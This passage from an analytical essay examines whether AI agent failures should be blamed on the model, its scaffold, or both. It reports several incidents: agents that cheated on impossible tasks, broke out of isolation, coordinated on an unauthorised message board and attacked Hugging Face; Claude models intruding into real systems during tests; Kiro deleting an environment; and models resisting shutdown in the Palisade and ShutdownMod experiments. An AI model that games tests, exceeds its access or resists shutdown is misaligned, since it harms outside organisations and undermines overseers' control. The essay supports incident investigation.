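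The blog post names four patterns in the models' behaviour: cheating on tasks, continuing to work on tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without authorisation and adopting goals from one another. It also names failures outside the models. OpenAI had not applied its product safeguards to these tests or run its monitors of the models' reasoning on them, and it handled early warnings badly. The technical report attributes the behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", in which OpenAI includes the impossible tasks, the models' persistence over long periods and the messages between them.

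OpenAI supports its explanation with several comparisons, and each draws attention to a different cause:

- **Between tasks:** None of its models had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks. These were 22% of all tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board.
- **Between scaffolds:** In a later test, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI used a harness and system prompt from one of its products.
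- **Between stages of training:** More complex forms of cheating became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model involved.

The comparison between scaffolds is strong evidence that the test set-up mattered, though OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary. OpenAI names the ChatGPT harness in one passage and the Codex harness in another. Because the harness and the prompt changed together, the comparison doesn't separate their effects. It also doesn't show whether a more cautious model would have stayed within bounds in the original set-up.

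OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But an alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and one of OpenAI's teams had already noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. The technical report acknowledges that these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the blog post, published the same day, OpenAI writes that they "should have", which admits that OpenAI fell short and not only that an earlier response was possible.

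News outlets emphasized different causes from the same material. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with the missed warnings, while CyberScoop reported that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, also investigated the incident. Two of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 took part in the attack. According to the report, impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. Some agents could also run for many days, and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands at once, which made large joint projects possible.

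About 95% of the agents in the attack ran OpenAI's internal research model and about 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol. These percentages don't show that the internal model was more likely to attack, because each model's likelihood of attacking also depends on how many of its agents had the opportunity.

METR and OpenAI describe the agents' motive differently. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR concludes that they attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, not to steal the answers. OpenAI also discusses the agents' mistaken beliefs about the scorer, so the accounts differ partly in emphasis. But the difference could affect the remedy, since hiding the answers more securely would not stop agents that wanted information about the scorer.

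The terms of METR's investigation explain much of what it left in the background. OpenAI chose the dates in scope and could redact non-public information. The scope excluded earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies, and whether the safety classifiers used in products would have prevented the attack. METR did think those classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

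Neither OpenAI's explanation of the behaviour nor METR's treats weaknesses in Hugging Face's own systems as a main cause, even though the intrusion depended on them. Few people would object, just as few would call a weak lock the cause of a burglary. Hugging Face's security team, however, would have good reason to start with those weaknesses.

### Two customers of the same testing company

After OpenAI disclosed the intrusion, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs from its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The prompt had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. But the machines were online because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular, which supplied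 the test environment.

Anthropic names several other conditions outside the models. Its prompt didn't specify which systems were off limits, nobody had properly checked the internet connections before the tests, and neither company had monitored the runs closely enough. Anthropic considers the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure".

One of its reasons is that the models had received false information, so their belief that the targets were simulated was "arguably" reasonable. It also compares the incident with the OpenAI one, in which the models broke out of an isolated environment, whereas the Claude models used a connection that was already open. That comparison makes the open connection stand out as the cause.

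Anthropic's post also compares three models that had the same false information and an open connection but behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that the systems were real. Claude Mythos 5 considered that possibility but wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. An internal research model stopped once it had evidence that its target was real. The shared conditions can't explain why one model stopped and another continued. Different dispositions might, but the models were also working on different tasks, and Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three incidents. Anthropic also criticises Mythos 5's behaviour and plans further training, so its account does include the model's part, though overall it puts more weight on the harness.

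Anthropic wrote this account after a review with Irregular, and said it was discussing an independent review with METR. Anthropic acknowledges that many factors contributed, but says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That commitment is about who will fix the problems, and Anthropic could make it without claiming to be the only cause.

Meta disclosed a similar incident the following week. A spokesperson said "a misconfiguration by Irregular" had inadvertently given one of Meta's models internet access during a test (CNN, quoted in Willison 2026). Meta added that the model had "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service" (The Star, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026).

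These statements mention what the model did but attribute fault only to Irregular. They say little about what the prompt had told the model, whether Meta had checked the environment, or why the model attacked a real system. But Meta was making an early statement to the press, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company had promised a full retrospective.

Irregular told Reuters that the problem in Meta's test was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue", according to Shepparton News' *Meta's AI model hacked another company during testing*. It was presumably referring to the issue that Anthropic had disclosed. If so, the two customers described the same problem differently. Anthropic described a misunderstanding with Irregular and said that both companies could have done more to prevent the incidents, while Meta attributed the misconfiguration to Irregular. Both descriptions could be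 accurate, since the customers may have had different agreements with Irregular. They agree that the machines were online but differ over who should have made sure they were offline.

A letter to Meta from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) describes misconfiguration errors with testing partners as "unacceptable when the stakes are this high", without denying that one occurred. It calls for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations. If such standards required developers to check their partners' environments, a developer that blamed a partner's misconfiguration would also be admitting that its own checks had failed.

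### Amazon's "not AI"

Amazon goes further in explaining its December 2025 outage, blaming "user error" and explicitly ruling out AI as the cause. It traces the error to a misconfigured role, meaning a set of access rights. Its coding agent Kiro chose to delete and recreate an environment, according to the Financial Times account that CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* summarises.

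Amazon doesn't deny that AI was present, but The Decoder quotes its statement that it was "a coincidence that AI tools were involved". PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* reports a spokesperson's further statement that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that users decide which actions it may take. These statements emphasise the user's settings over Kiro's choice of such a drastic step. Amazon operates the service that failed, employs the engineers and sells Kiro.

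Amazon argues that any tool could have caused the outage. That shows the access rights were dangerous whoever used them, but not that Kiro made no difference. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* replies that a person could have made the same error, but in this case an AI agent did. To decide whether Kiro's involvement was a coincidence, we would need to know how often engineers with the same access and the same task would have deleted the environment. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools. This supports its claim well if it measured both rates, but only weakly if it never compared them.

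The default setting does give Amazon a better argument. If somebody had turned off Kiro's requests for authorisation, or had approved the deletion, that human decision would have been one of several causes. It might still have been reasonable for someone who expected Kiro to make only small changes.

The rules at the time also affect what seems abnormal. The Decoder reported that AWS began requiring peer review only after the outages. The lack of a second reviewer in December therefore broke no such rule and was easy to treat as background. If the same outage happened now without a review, investigators might well name the missing review as the cause, although it would have played the same part as it did in December.

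### Useful selection and self-interested selection

The best defence of these explanations is Hitchcock and Knobe's account of the purpose of causal judgements. A company can't repair everything at once, and a complete list of causes would include the electricity supply. Naming a missing safeguard helps engineers decide where to start. OpenAI, for example, now requires monitoring of the models' reasoning in all tests where its more capable models use tools. This is sensible even if the missing monitoring was no more of a cause than the impossible tasks.

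But different parties can change different things. If a company defends its choice of cause on these grounds, we should expect it to emphasise things within its own control. OpenAI and Anthropic largely do so, naming their own training, prompts, checks and monitoring. Meta's first statement does less well because it names only a supplier's fault, although Meta could presumably have checked the supplier's work. Amazon's case is mixed, because it controls its engineers' access rights and has changed its procedures, but its explanation also clears a product it sells.

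Amazon's access controls may well have been misconfigured, and the fact that this explanation suits Amazon is no evidence against it. But Amazon's interest is a reason to ask which comparison it made and whether it would accept the same argument from someone else. If Amazon can clear Kiro by arguing that any tool could have done it, the user should be able to use the same defense and argue that any customer could have made this mistake.

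Newspapers also have an interest in the answer, because they get a better story if an AI tool brought down a cloud service. Companies can benefit commercially even from criticising themselves. OpenAI's report is frank about its models' misbehaviour, but it also tells customers that the safeguards in its products would have flagged the attack.

Outside investigators can reduce this problem, though they have pressures of their own. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. It says it knew its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and that this affected some of its decisions during drafting, but it stands by its conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted investigators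 to have access and editorial independence like those of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

METR has since called for broader independent investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. Investigators with enough access to do this could test a company's explanation instead of relying on it. They would still have to decide whether to compare the agents that attacked Hugging Face with agents on solvable tasks, with the same model in a product, or with a more cautious model in the same test.

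## When is "it was the model" or "it was the scaffold" correct?

Some failures can be blamed on the model or the scaffold alone. If the scaffold's parser rejects every correct reply, the parser is at fault, whichever model sent the reply. The claim that the question of blame is ill-posed is useful only if it allows for such cases, and critics can reasonably doubt that it does.

### Objections to the claim

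One objection is that the claim is trivial. Every event depends on many conditions, and the database deletion also required electricity and a working network. If a failure counts as joint whenever it depended on both the model and the scaffold, then every agent failure is joint, because a model without a scaffold only produces text.

The stronger thesis is that people who compare the same run with different reasonable alternatives will blame different components. They would not disagree in this way about electricity, because every alternative model and scaffold would have needed it too. The stronger thesis can also be false, as it would be for most of the bugs reported in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, which did not depend on any particular response from the model.

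Another objection is that engineers regularly find single defects and fix them. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the models:

- a lower default for how much the model reasons before answering
- a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour
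- a new instruction in the prompt to write less

Anthropic had reversed or fixed all three changes by 20 April. The changes had not affected customers who used the same models through its API.

The question sometimes has an answer, and in this example "it was the scaffold" is a fair summary. The models worked normally in other software, and each change affected more than one model. Anthropic had added the instruction to write less because Opus 4.7 tends to be verbose, but on one evaluation it lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%.

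The most important practical objection is that blaming an interaction can excuse everyone. The model's developer blames the scaffold, the scaffold's developer blames the model, and neither changes anything. But if a different model or a different scaffold would have saved the database, both developers could have prevented the loss, so neither is excused. *The Law of Stop* (2026) makes a similar point about halting an AI system, which depends on what the model produces, what the program running it may do, and who controls those permissions. The excuse works only if people can claim an interaction without evidence, so anyone who calls a failure joint should have to demonstrate it, just like anyone who blames one component.

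### A verdict that survives other comparisons

The definition of an ill-posed question suggests when a single answer is correct. An answer that flips when someone chooses a slightly different comparison is unreliable, so an investigator can justify naming one component if the verdict survives every reasonable choice of contrast. For "it was the scaffold", this means that:

- the failure persists when any reasonable replacement model runs in the same scaffold
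- the failure disappears when the same model runs in any reasonable replacement scaffold

"It was the model" is correct when a different model would have prevented the failure and no available scaffold would have. Neither verdict is correct for the deleted database, because a more cautious model would have saved it, and so would a scaffold that kept the rule. "It was the scaffold" would be correct if every available model would have deleted the database without the rule.

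A reasonable replacement should be able to do the task, be something people could realistically have used for it, and not be built specially to hide the suspected fault. The last condition matters because almost any defect in one component disappears if engineers design the other component around it. These conditions still leave room for argument, and an investigator with an interest in the result could choose replacements that favour one side, so it helps to fix the list of replacements before running any tests.

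No investigator can test every reasonable replacement, so the verdict always goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Knowing the mechanism can make up for some missing tests. For example, Anthropic observed its deletion bug only with its own models, but code that deletes the record of a model's reasoning would do so for any model.

### The swap test

To apply the criterion, an investigator reruns the same task in four configurations: the original model and scaffold as a control, a new model in the old scaffold, the old model in a new scaffold, and a new model in a new scaffold. Every run uses the same starting state and definition of failure, as in the large crossed experiments.

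A swap "repairs" the failure if it lowers the failure rate by some amount chosen in advance. There are five main patterns:

| Result | New model, old scaffold | Old model, new scaffold | Both new | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the model swap repairs | Works | Fails | Works | "It was the model" |
| Only the scaffold swap repairs | Fails | Works | Works | "It was the scaffold" |
| Either swap repairs | Works | Works | Works | A joint failure that needed both components |
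| Only both together repair | Fails | Fails | Works | Two faults, each enough to cause the failure |
| Nothing repairs | Fails | Fails | Fails | A cause outside both, or a fault that the replacements share |

*Finding the Right Fit* (2026) describes a failure that probably belongs in the third row. A command hung during a task. The openJiuwen scaffold had a time limit, so the model received an error and recovered. In the PI scaffold, the model received no response after the same hang. A different model might also have avoided the problem, since GPT-6 sets its own time limit on 56% to 67% of its commands in PI.

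The fourth row would apply to a model that ignores standing rules in a scaffold that also loses them. Switching to an attentive model alone would not help because the model would never see the rule, and fixing the scaffold alone would only deliver the rule to a model that ignores it. As with C1 and C2, testing one change at a time would wrongly suggest that neither the model nor the scaffold was at fault. In the last row, the task may be impossible or the grading software may be broken.

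Changing both components can also cancel the improvement from changing one. In the SWE-bench-45 results of Zhang and colleagues, replacing DeepSeek with MiniMax in OpenCode nearly doubles the success rate, but also replacing OpenCode with Codex CLI removes the gain. The new pair has its own problem, so we can learn little from it about the original failure.

Testing only one replacement model and one replacement scaffold gives weak evidence, whichever pattern appears. For example, Kimi's failure at office work in Codex CLI would fall in the third row if the investigator tried OpenCode, but in the first row if they tried Pi CLI. A replacement also differs from the original in many ways, so if it fixes the failure, we still can't tell which difference mattered.

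A replacement similar to the original component can share its fault. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) reports results for 30 configurations, which combined two models from one company with three ways of giving feedback and repeated each combination five times. At least half of the configurations failed 23 of the 55 coding tasks, and all 30 failed at least one task in common. Swapping one model for the other would often not have fixed the failure, and an investigator might then have wrongly concluded that the model was not at fault.

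The comparison also depends on how many models and scaffolds were tested. According to *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), changing the model moved pass rates by up to 16.8 percentage points, while changing the scaffold moved them by only 4.9 to 7.2. But the model range covers twelve models and the two scaffold ranges cover five and three scaffolds, and testing more options makes an extreme result more likely.

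### How many runs it takes

Because models behave partly at random, a swap can seem to repair a failure by luck. Suppose the original pair fails 30% of the time and a replacement would fail 10% of the time. An investigator wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference, which statisticians call 80% power, with the usual 5% risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist. The number of runs needed in each configuration, or cell, is approximately

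n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% risk and the 80% power. With 0.3 and 0.1, this gives 7.84 × 0.30 / 0.04, or about 60 runs. The four cells need about 240 runs between them. With three replacements on each side there are 16 cells, which need about 960.

Ten runs per cell are far too few to detect a difference of this size, because the better configuration would fail at least as often as the worse one in about one comparison in five. Larger effects need far fewer runs, and fewer than ten per cell are enough to tell 90% from 10%. Rare failures are the hardest to compare, since telling a rate of 0.1% from 0.03% takes about 21,000 runs per cell. For these, it makes more sense to start each rerun from a context saved just before the failure, where it is more likely to recur.

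An experiment that is too small can miss the effect of the model or the scaffold. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, the stronger model solved 85% to 89% of the tasks and the weaker one 44% to 49%, while three ways for the scaffold to give feedback made no statistically significant difference. As the paper notes, this is not evidence that feedback has zero effect. The experiment had only an 11% chance of detecting a feedback effect as large as the one it observed, and would have needed about 467 tasks instead of 55 to raise that chance to 80%.

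### Clear cases

A parser that expects the wrong format can make every model fail a task, even models that do the work correctly. *SWE-Cycle* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, has a task that required the agent to set up Apache Lucene, a search library, so that its tests would run. The agent succeeded, and a separate check confirmed that all 108 tests passed. But the grading software couldn't read the results, because its parser expected the output format of a different build tool.

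This parser belongs to the grading software, not the agent's scaffold, but the same reasoning applies to a parser inside an agent. A quick way to test such software is to give it an answer known to be correct. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* did this with 50 coding tasks, and its own grading software rejected the correct solution to 23 of them. These rejections could not be a model's fault because no model had taken part. In three cases, the parser misread the test output because it contained colour codes.

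Two parts of the software can also contradict each other. In a case from *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a revised prompt asked for a list of findings. The agent returned a valid list with correct contents, but the scoring script crashed because it expected a different structure. A model could have avoided the crash only by disobeying the prompt.

Other parser bugs depend on how a model writes. Gringras found that one scoring program looked for a single capital letter as the answer to a multiple-choice question, and read the "I" in "I can determine that..." as option I. Fixing this reduced a measured gap from 48 percentage points to 15. A model that answered with a bare letter would have avoided the bug, so a swap test could show that changing either the model or the parser repairs the failure. But beginning a sentence with "I" is not a defect. Swap tests can show what a failure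 depended on, but investigators also need to know what each part was supposed to do before they can call one defective.

If the model is clearly at fault, the same error should recur when the model runs in a different scaffold. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example in which the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. At first the scaffold seemed responsible, because an optional "Nerdy" personality, created by a special prompt, accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins.

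OpenAI then found that a reward used to train this personality had favoured answers containing such creatures. During training, mentions of goblins rose at nearly the same relative rate with and without the Nerdy prompt. GPT-5.5 never launched with that personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4, and employees noticed the habit in Codex too. "It was the model" is therefore correct for GPT-5.5, although the prompt affected how often earlier models mentioned these creatures.

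OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress the goblins. If that version of Codex counted as a reasonable replacement scaffold, swapping the scaffold would also fix the failure, and the verdict against the model would no longer hold. The criterion therefore excludes components built to hide the suspected fault. By the same rule, a model trained never to write backticks is not a reasonable replacement in the Gemini-CLI case.

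Recurring errors in ordinary agent work are harder to interpret. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) analysed 6,028 runs by three models, each in two scaffolds. Wrong facts, faulty algorithms and changes that broke hidden tests were the main problems for every model in both scaffolds. This supports a general claim about current models, as do the epistemic errors that Zhao and colleagues found in all 21 of their configurations. But the same kind of error can have different causes in different runs, so neither result is enough to identify the cause of a particular failure.

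*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) is too quick to blame a model. When GLM-5.3-Flash worked through a series of coding requests, it broke tests that should have kept passing in 26% of cases in one scaffold and in 36% to 62% in others. The paper calls this "a property of the model". The model fails in every scaffold, so it is probably part of the cause, but the failure rate can more than double depending on the scaffold, so it isn't a property of the model alone.

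### Did the models resist being shut down?

In 2025, Palisade Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, reported that several models had interfered with a mechanism that was about to shut them down. Each model solved arithmetic problems on an isolated computer, running a command to fetch each one. Partway through, a message warned that fetching another problem would shut the machine down. Some models changed the shutdown script and carried on. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) gives Palisade's later figures for thirteen models. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time.

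Some readers took this as a sign of self-preservation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, suspected that the instructions were ambiguous, since they told the model to finish the problems and then announced a shutdown that would prevent it. They built a similar test and varied the instructions, with 1,000 runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro in each condition:

| What the model was told | Runs in which it complied at once |
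|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until the warning | 7% |
| In advance, to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| That allowing shutdown takes precedence over everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| The original instructions, with the shutdown request after the task | 100% |

They counted any other action as non-compliance, even looking at a file, whereas Palisade counted only successful interference, so the 93% non-compliance in the first row can't be compared with Palisade's rates.

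The last two rows are the best evidence against a strong drive for self-preservation. A model with such a drive should have resisted most when it faced replacement, and it would have had a reason to resist even after finishing its task. The third row is harder to interpret because the new instructions both settled which instruction took priority and told the model to comply by continuing to request the next problem. Some earlier failures had occurred because the model treated doing nothing as compliance.

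The clarified instructions also worked on o3 and o4-mini, with no resistance in 500 runs of each. A participant in a one-week BlueDot project used Palisade's code to repeat part of the comparison. o4-mini resisted in about 15 of 100 runs with Palisade's instructions and in none of 100 with instructions modelled on DeepMind's. Seeing no resistance in 100 runs is still consistent with a true resistance rate of up to about 3%.

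Palisade's response showed less disagreement than the headlines suggested. One of its researchers said that Palisade had never claimed a survival motive, and agreed that the behaviour came largely from something like a drive to complete the task. But the researcher pointed out that telling models to put shutdown first had not stopped the resistance in all of them. According to Thorstad, a plain instruction to allow shutdown reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When the instruction added that Grok 4 should allow shutdown even if it interfered with the task, the figure was 67%. An instruction that shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction" reduced it to 2%.

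In the swap test, the failing pair is Grok 4 with the plain instruction. Replacing Grok 4 with GPT-5 lowers the failure rate from 72% to 0%, and replacing the plain instruction with the strongest one lowers it to 2%. Either swap repairs the failure, so neither "it was the model" nor "it was the instructions" is correct. The plain instruction's ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 received the same instruction and complied.

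The changes in wording show that the behaviour depended heavily on the instructions, which is evidence against a fixed drive that operates whatever the model is told. But the model may still have contributed. A glass packed in foam is fragile even though it doesn't break when dropped. Similarly, a model can be disposed to put its task before a shutdown request when instructions conflict, even if clear instructions keep that disposition from showing. This disposition could matter for safety without any survival motive, since being shut down would interfere with many tasks. Thorstad cautions, however, that Palisade studied a single task in which continuing did no harm, and that most of the thirteen models gave little sign of widespread resistance.

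In a 2026 follow-up, the change was to the scaffold as well as the wording. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, inserted shutdown requests into recorded agent sessions and gave the agent a tool for checking that the request carried its operator's digital signature. They also ran a version without the tool, in which the request was plain text that anyone might have planted. The percentages of responses that failed to comply on Terminal-Bench 2 were:

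| Model | With signature check | Without | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7 | 47.5 | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5 | 6.7 | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9 | 29.1 | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1 | 4.0 | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4 | 7.3 | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3 | 3.7 | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0 | 23.0 | 1 of 32 |

The last column comes from a separate test in which the request was hidden in a file or query result, so stopping was a mistake. Fable 5 ignored nearly all of these planted requests, which suggests that some of its 23% was caution about unverified messages rather than resistance to shutdown.

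Qwen without the signature check is another case where the model and the scaffold both contribute. Replacing Qwen with Fable 5 roughly halves the rate, adding the check cuts it to a quarter, and doing both brings it to zero. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the runs without the check tested one point per session for each kind of request, while the runs with it tested ten.

Clearer authority didn't remove every failure. In recorded sessions with real developers, 1.4% of 21,000 responses failed to comply. About 180 of those failures (60.8%) came after the tool had confirmed that the request was genuine, so doubt about the sender is a poor explanation for them. Some models wrote that they wanted to finish or submit their work first, although Biyani and colleagues caution that stated reasons don't establish a model's underlying motivation.

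A scaffold could have stopped all of these agents by ending the program without relying on the model to comply. An operator who wants to be sure of halting an agent has good reason to build one. But it would stop compliant and resistant models alike, so it can't be used as the replacement scaffold in a test of which models resist.

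## What can an investigation report instead of a single cause?

If a swap test shows that replacing either the model or the scaffold would have prevented a failure, an investigator can't truthfully name one of them as the only cause. Answering "both" is true but not very useful, because engineers still don't know which changes would have been enough or who should make them. Safety engineers have long reported accidents with several causes, and investigators of AI agents can borrow many of their methods.

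### Combinations of conditions

A fault tree is a diagram that starts from an unwanted event and breaks it down, through "and" and "or" branches, into basic conditions. According to Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Mylius applied the method to AI incidents in 2024, using language models to infer candidate causes from incident reports. An investigator can read two useful lists off such a tree:

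- A **minimal cut set** is a smallest combination of conditions that is enough to produce the failure.
- A **minimal path set** is a smallest set of conditions whose removal prevents the failure, even if all the other conditions hold.

For the deleted database and its variant, the lists are:

| | Minimal cut sets | Minimal path sets |
|---|---|---|
| Original | {M, C, P, A} | {M}, {C}, {P}, {A} |
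| Variant | {M, C1, P, A} and {M, C2, P, A} | {M}, {P}, {A}, {C1, C2} |

Every path set must contain at least one member of every cut set, because otherwise a complete cut set would remain. In the variant, restoring only the reference to the notes file (C1) leaves the cut set {M, C2, P, A} intact, so the engineers have to repair both memory faults or remove one of the other conditions.

The cut sets are the sufficient sets that Mackie and Wright used to define causes, but the investigator reports the whole sets and doesn't go on to rank their members. This avoids some of the earlier disputes. The two engineers who modelled the lost rule with different intermediate variables named opposite causes, but they would write down the same cut sets because their equations give the same result for every combination of C1 and C2. A developer could shrink the model's Shapley share by listing more missing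 safeguards, but adding a missing second reviewer to these lists only adds one more way to prevent the deletion, and {M} remains a path set.

The lists still depend on what each condition is compared with. The investigator should define "without M", for example as a model that stops to ask. If the model behaves partly at random, removing a condition may only make the failure rarer. If restoring the rule cut deletions from six runs in ten to two in ten, {C} would not strictly be a path set, and the investigator should report the two rates instead. {P} would still be a path set, because the server refuses the command every time.

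A cut set can also help investigators estimate how often a failure will recur. Suppose compaction drops the rule in 2% of the sessions in which the agent meets an ambiguously named database, and the model then goes ahead with the deletion 60% of the time. If P and A always hold, the agent deletes the database in 0.02 × 0.6, or 1.2%, of those sessions. Halving either rate would halve the risk, and using a token with narrower permissions would remove it.

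### A finding with its configuration attached

"The model deletes databases when it is unsure" sounds like a fact about the model, but nobody can check it without knowing how the agent was set up. A finding that another engineer could test would include:

- the model's version and settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random its output is
- the scaffold's version, its prompts and its compaction settings
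- the available tools and permissions
- the number of runs, and how many of them failed
- the changes that the investigators tested, and the plausible ones that they didn't

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) give further reasons to record the configuration in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*. They analysed 695 incidents from two public databases and sorted the breakdowns between people and agents into 12 kinds, such as "no timely intervention" and "no effective repair". In 453 incidents, the user was involved in each of the agent's contributions. In the other 242, which they call high-autonomy, the agent worked on its own between points of human involvement. All 12 kinds of breakdown occurred at both levels of autonomy but took different forms.

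The main conclusion of one study of AI incidents is that what people could know, see, stop and undo depended on the configuration as well as the model. For example, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. An agent that could only report back would have returned a list. In 60 incidents, people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it, and 54 of these were high-autonomy cases.

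Wang and colleagues coded public reports rather than running the same model in several configurations, so they didn't measure the configuration's effect. They also point out that most of the high-autonomy incidents are recent, which makes it hard to separate the effect of greater autonomy from that of newer, more capable systems. The egg example is persuasive mainly because software obviously can't buy anything without access to a payment card.

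They also list facts that neither database records: the agent's level of autonomy, the number of actions between the last human input and the harm, whether a checkpoint existed, whether anyone could undo the result, and who suffered the harm. Public accounts of Amazon's December 2025 outage conflict on whether a checkpoint existed. Wang and colleagues write that the coding agent Kiro bypassed a two-person sign-off that production changes normally required, whereas The Decoder reported that Amazon introduced mandatory peer review only after the outages. An investigator would recommend different repairs depending on whether a safeguard failed or none existed.

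### Missing constraints

A fault tree contains only the conditions that somebody thought to include. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which helps investigators look further. She describes it in *Engineering a Safer World*. STAMP treats safety as enforcing constraints, such as "nobody deletes production data without approval". In this model, an accident happens when the controls that should enforce a constraint are inadequate.

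In this approach, a controller is any person, team or program that directs another part of the system. Each controller relies on a *process model*, a picture of the current state of whatever it controls, and needs feedback to keep that picture accurate. Leveson's *STPA Handbook*, a guide to using the same ideas before an accident, explains that causes include both component failures and unsafe interactions between parts that all work as designed. In the database example, the token did what its issuer had set it up to do.

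The matching procedure for investigating accidents is CAST, or Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory. It has five steps, which would look like this for the deleted database:

1. **Assemble the basic information.** The loss is the production data, and the hazard is that an agent can delete live data without approval. The investigators list the events in order and write down the questions they raise, such as why nobody noticed that the rule had gone.
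2. **Model the control structure.** The developer directs the agent through instructions, and the scaffold controls what the model receives and which commands run. A platform team controls the tokens. The model's developer influences its behaviour through training.
3. **Analyse each controller's part in the loss.** For each one, the investigators ask what it was responsible for, what it did, what information it had, and why its action made sense at the time. The developer reasonably thought her rule was still in force. The model's input no longer contained the rule.
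4. **Identify flaws in the structure as a whole.** Perhaps the scaffold's developers assumed that operators would give agents narrow tokens, while the platform team assumed that the scaffold would ask before deleting anything.
5. **Create an improvement program.** The investigators recommend changes to the control structure and arrange for somebody to check whether they work.

Red Hat's *better outage retrospectives*, which applies CAST to software outages, explains that the fourth step is separate because some factors span all the components. An investigator who examined the scaffold and the token separately could easily miss the pair of assumptions in the example, since each team's assumption is reasonable by itself.

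The third step also reveals that the developer could not see the compacted summary, a factor missing from the equation D = M ∧ C ∧ P ∧ A. If the scaffold had shown her the summary, or only a notice that it had dropped an instruction, she could have repeated the rule.

CAST has no natural stopping point. An investigator could keep asking why the company had hired so few security engineers, or why no regulator required narrow tokens, and two investigators could draw different control structures for the same accident. This resembles the earlier problem of choosing a causal model, but it matters less here because the investigators don't have to pick one cause from the structure they draw. If one of them leaves out the regulator, the findings about the token are still valid. *Translating Systems Thinking into Practice* describes multiple contributing factors, spread over several levels of an organisation,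 as a principle common to the systems models of accidents, of which STAMP is one.

### Factors specific to AI agents

Fault trees and CAST don't remind an investigator to ask about training data or context windows. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose a scheme that does, adapted from methods for studying human error in fields such as aviation. It has three groups of causes:

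- **System factors** stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data and feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt and the scaffolding code.
- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular situation, and concern the task, the tools and the available information.
- **Cognitive errors** are visible flaws in how the agent observes its inputs, interprets them, chooses an action or carries it out.

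Cognitive errors are the factors closest to the incident, but the other two groups of factors give rise to them. Ezell and colleagues stress that the term "cognitive errors" describes behaviour and doesn't imply a human-like mind.

The scheme doesn't follow the border between model and scaffold, since training and scaffolding are both system factors. For the deleted database, an investigator could fill it in as follows:

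| Finding | Place in the scheme |
|---|---|
| The model went ahead when unsure (M) | Cognitive error: choosing an action |
| Training did not teach it to ask | System factor: feedback or learning method |
| Compaction dropped the rule (C) | System factor: scaffolding |
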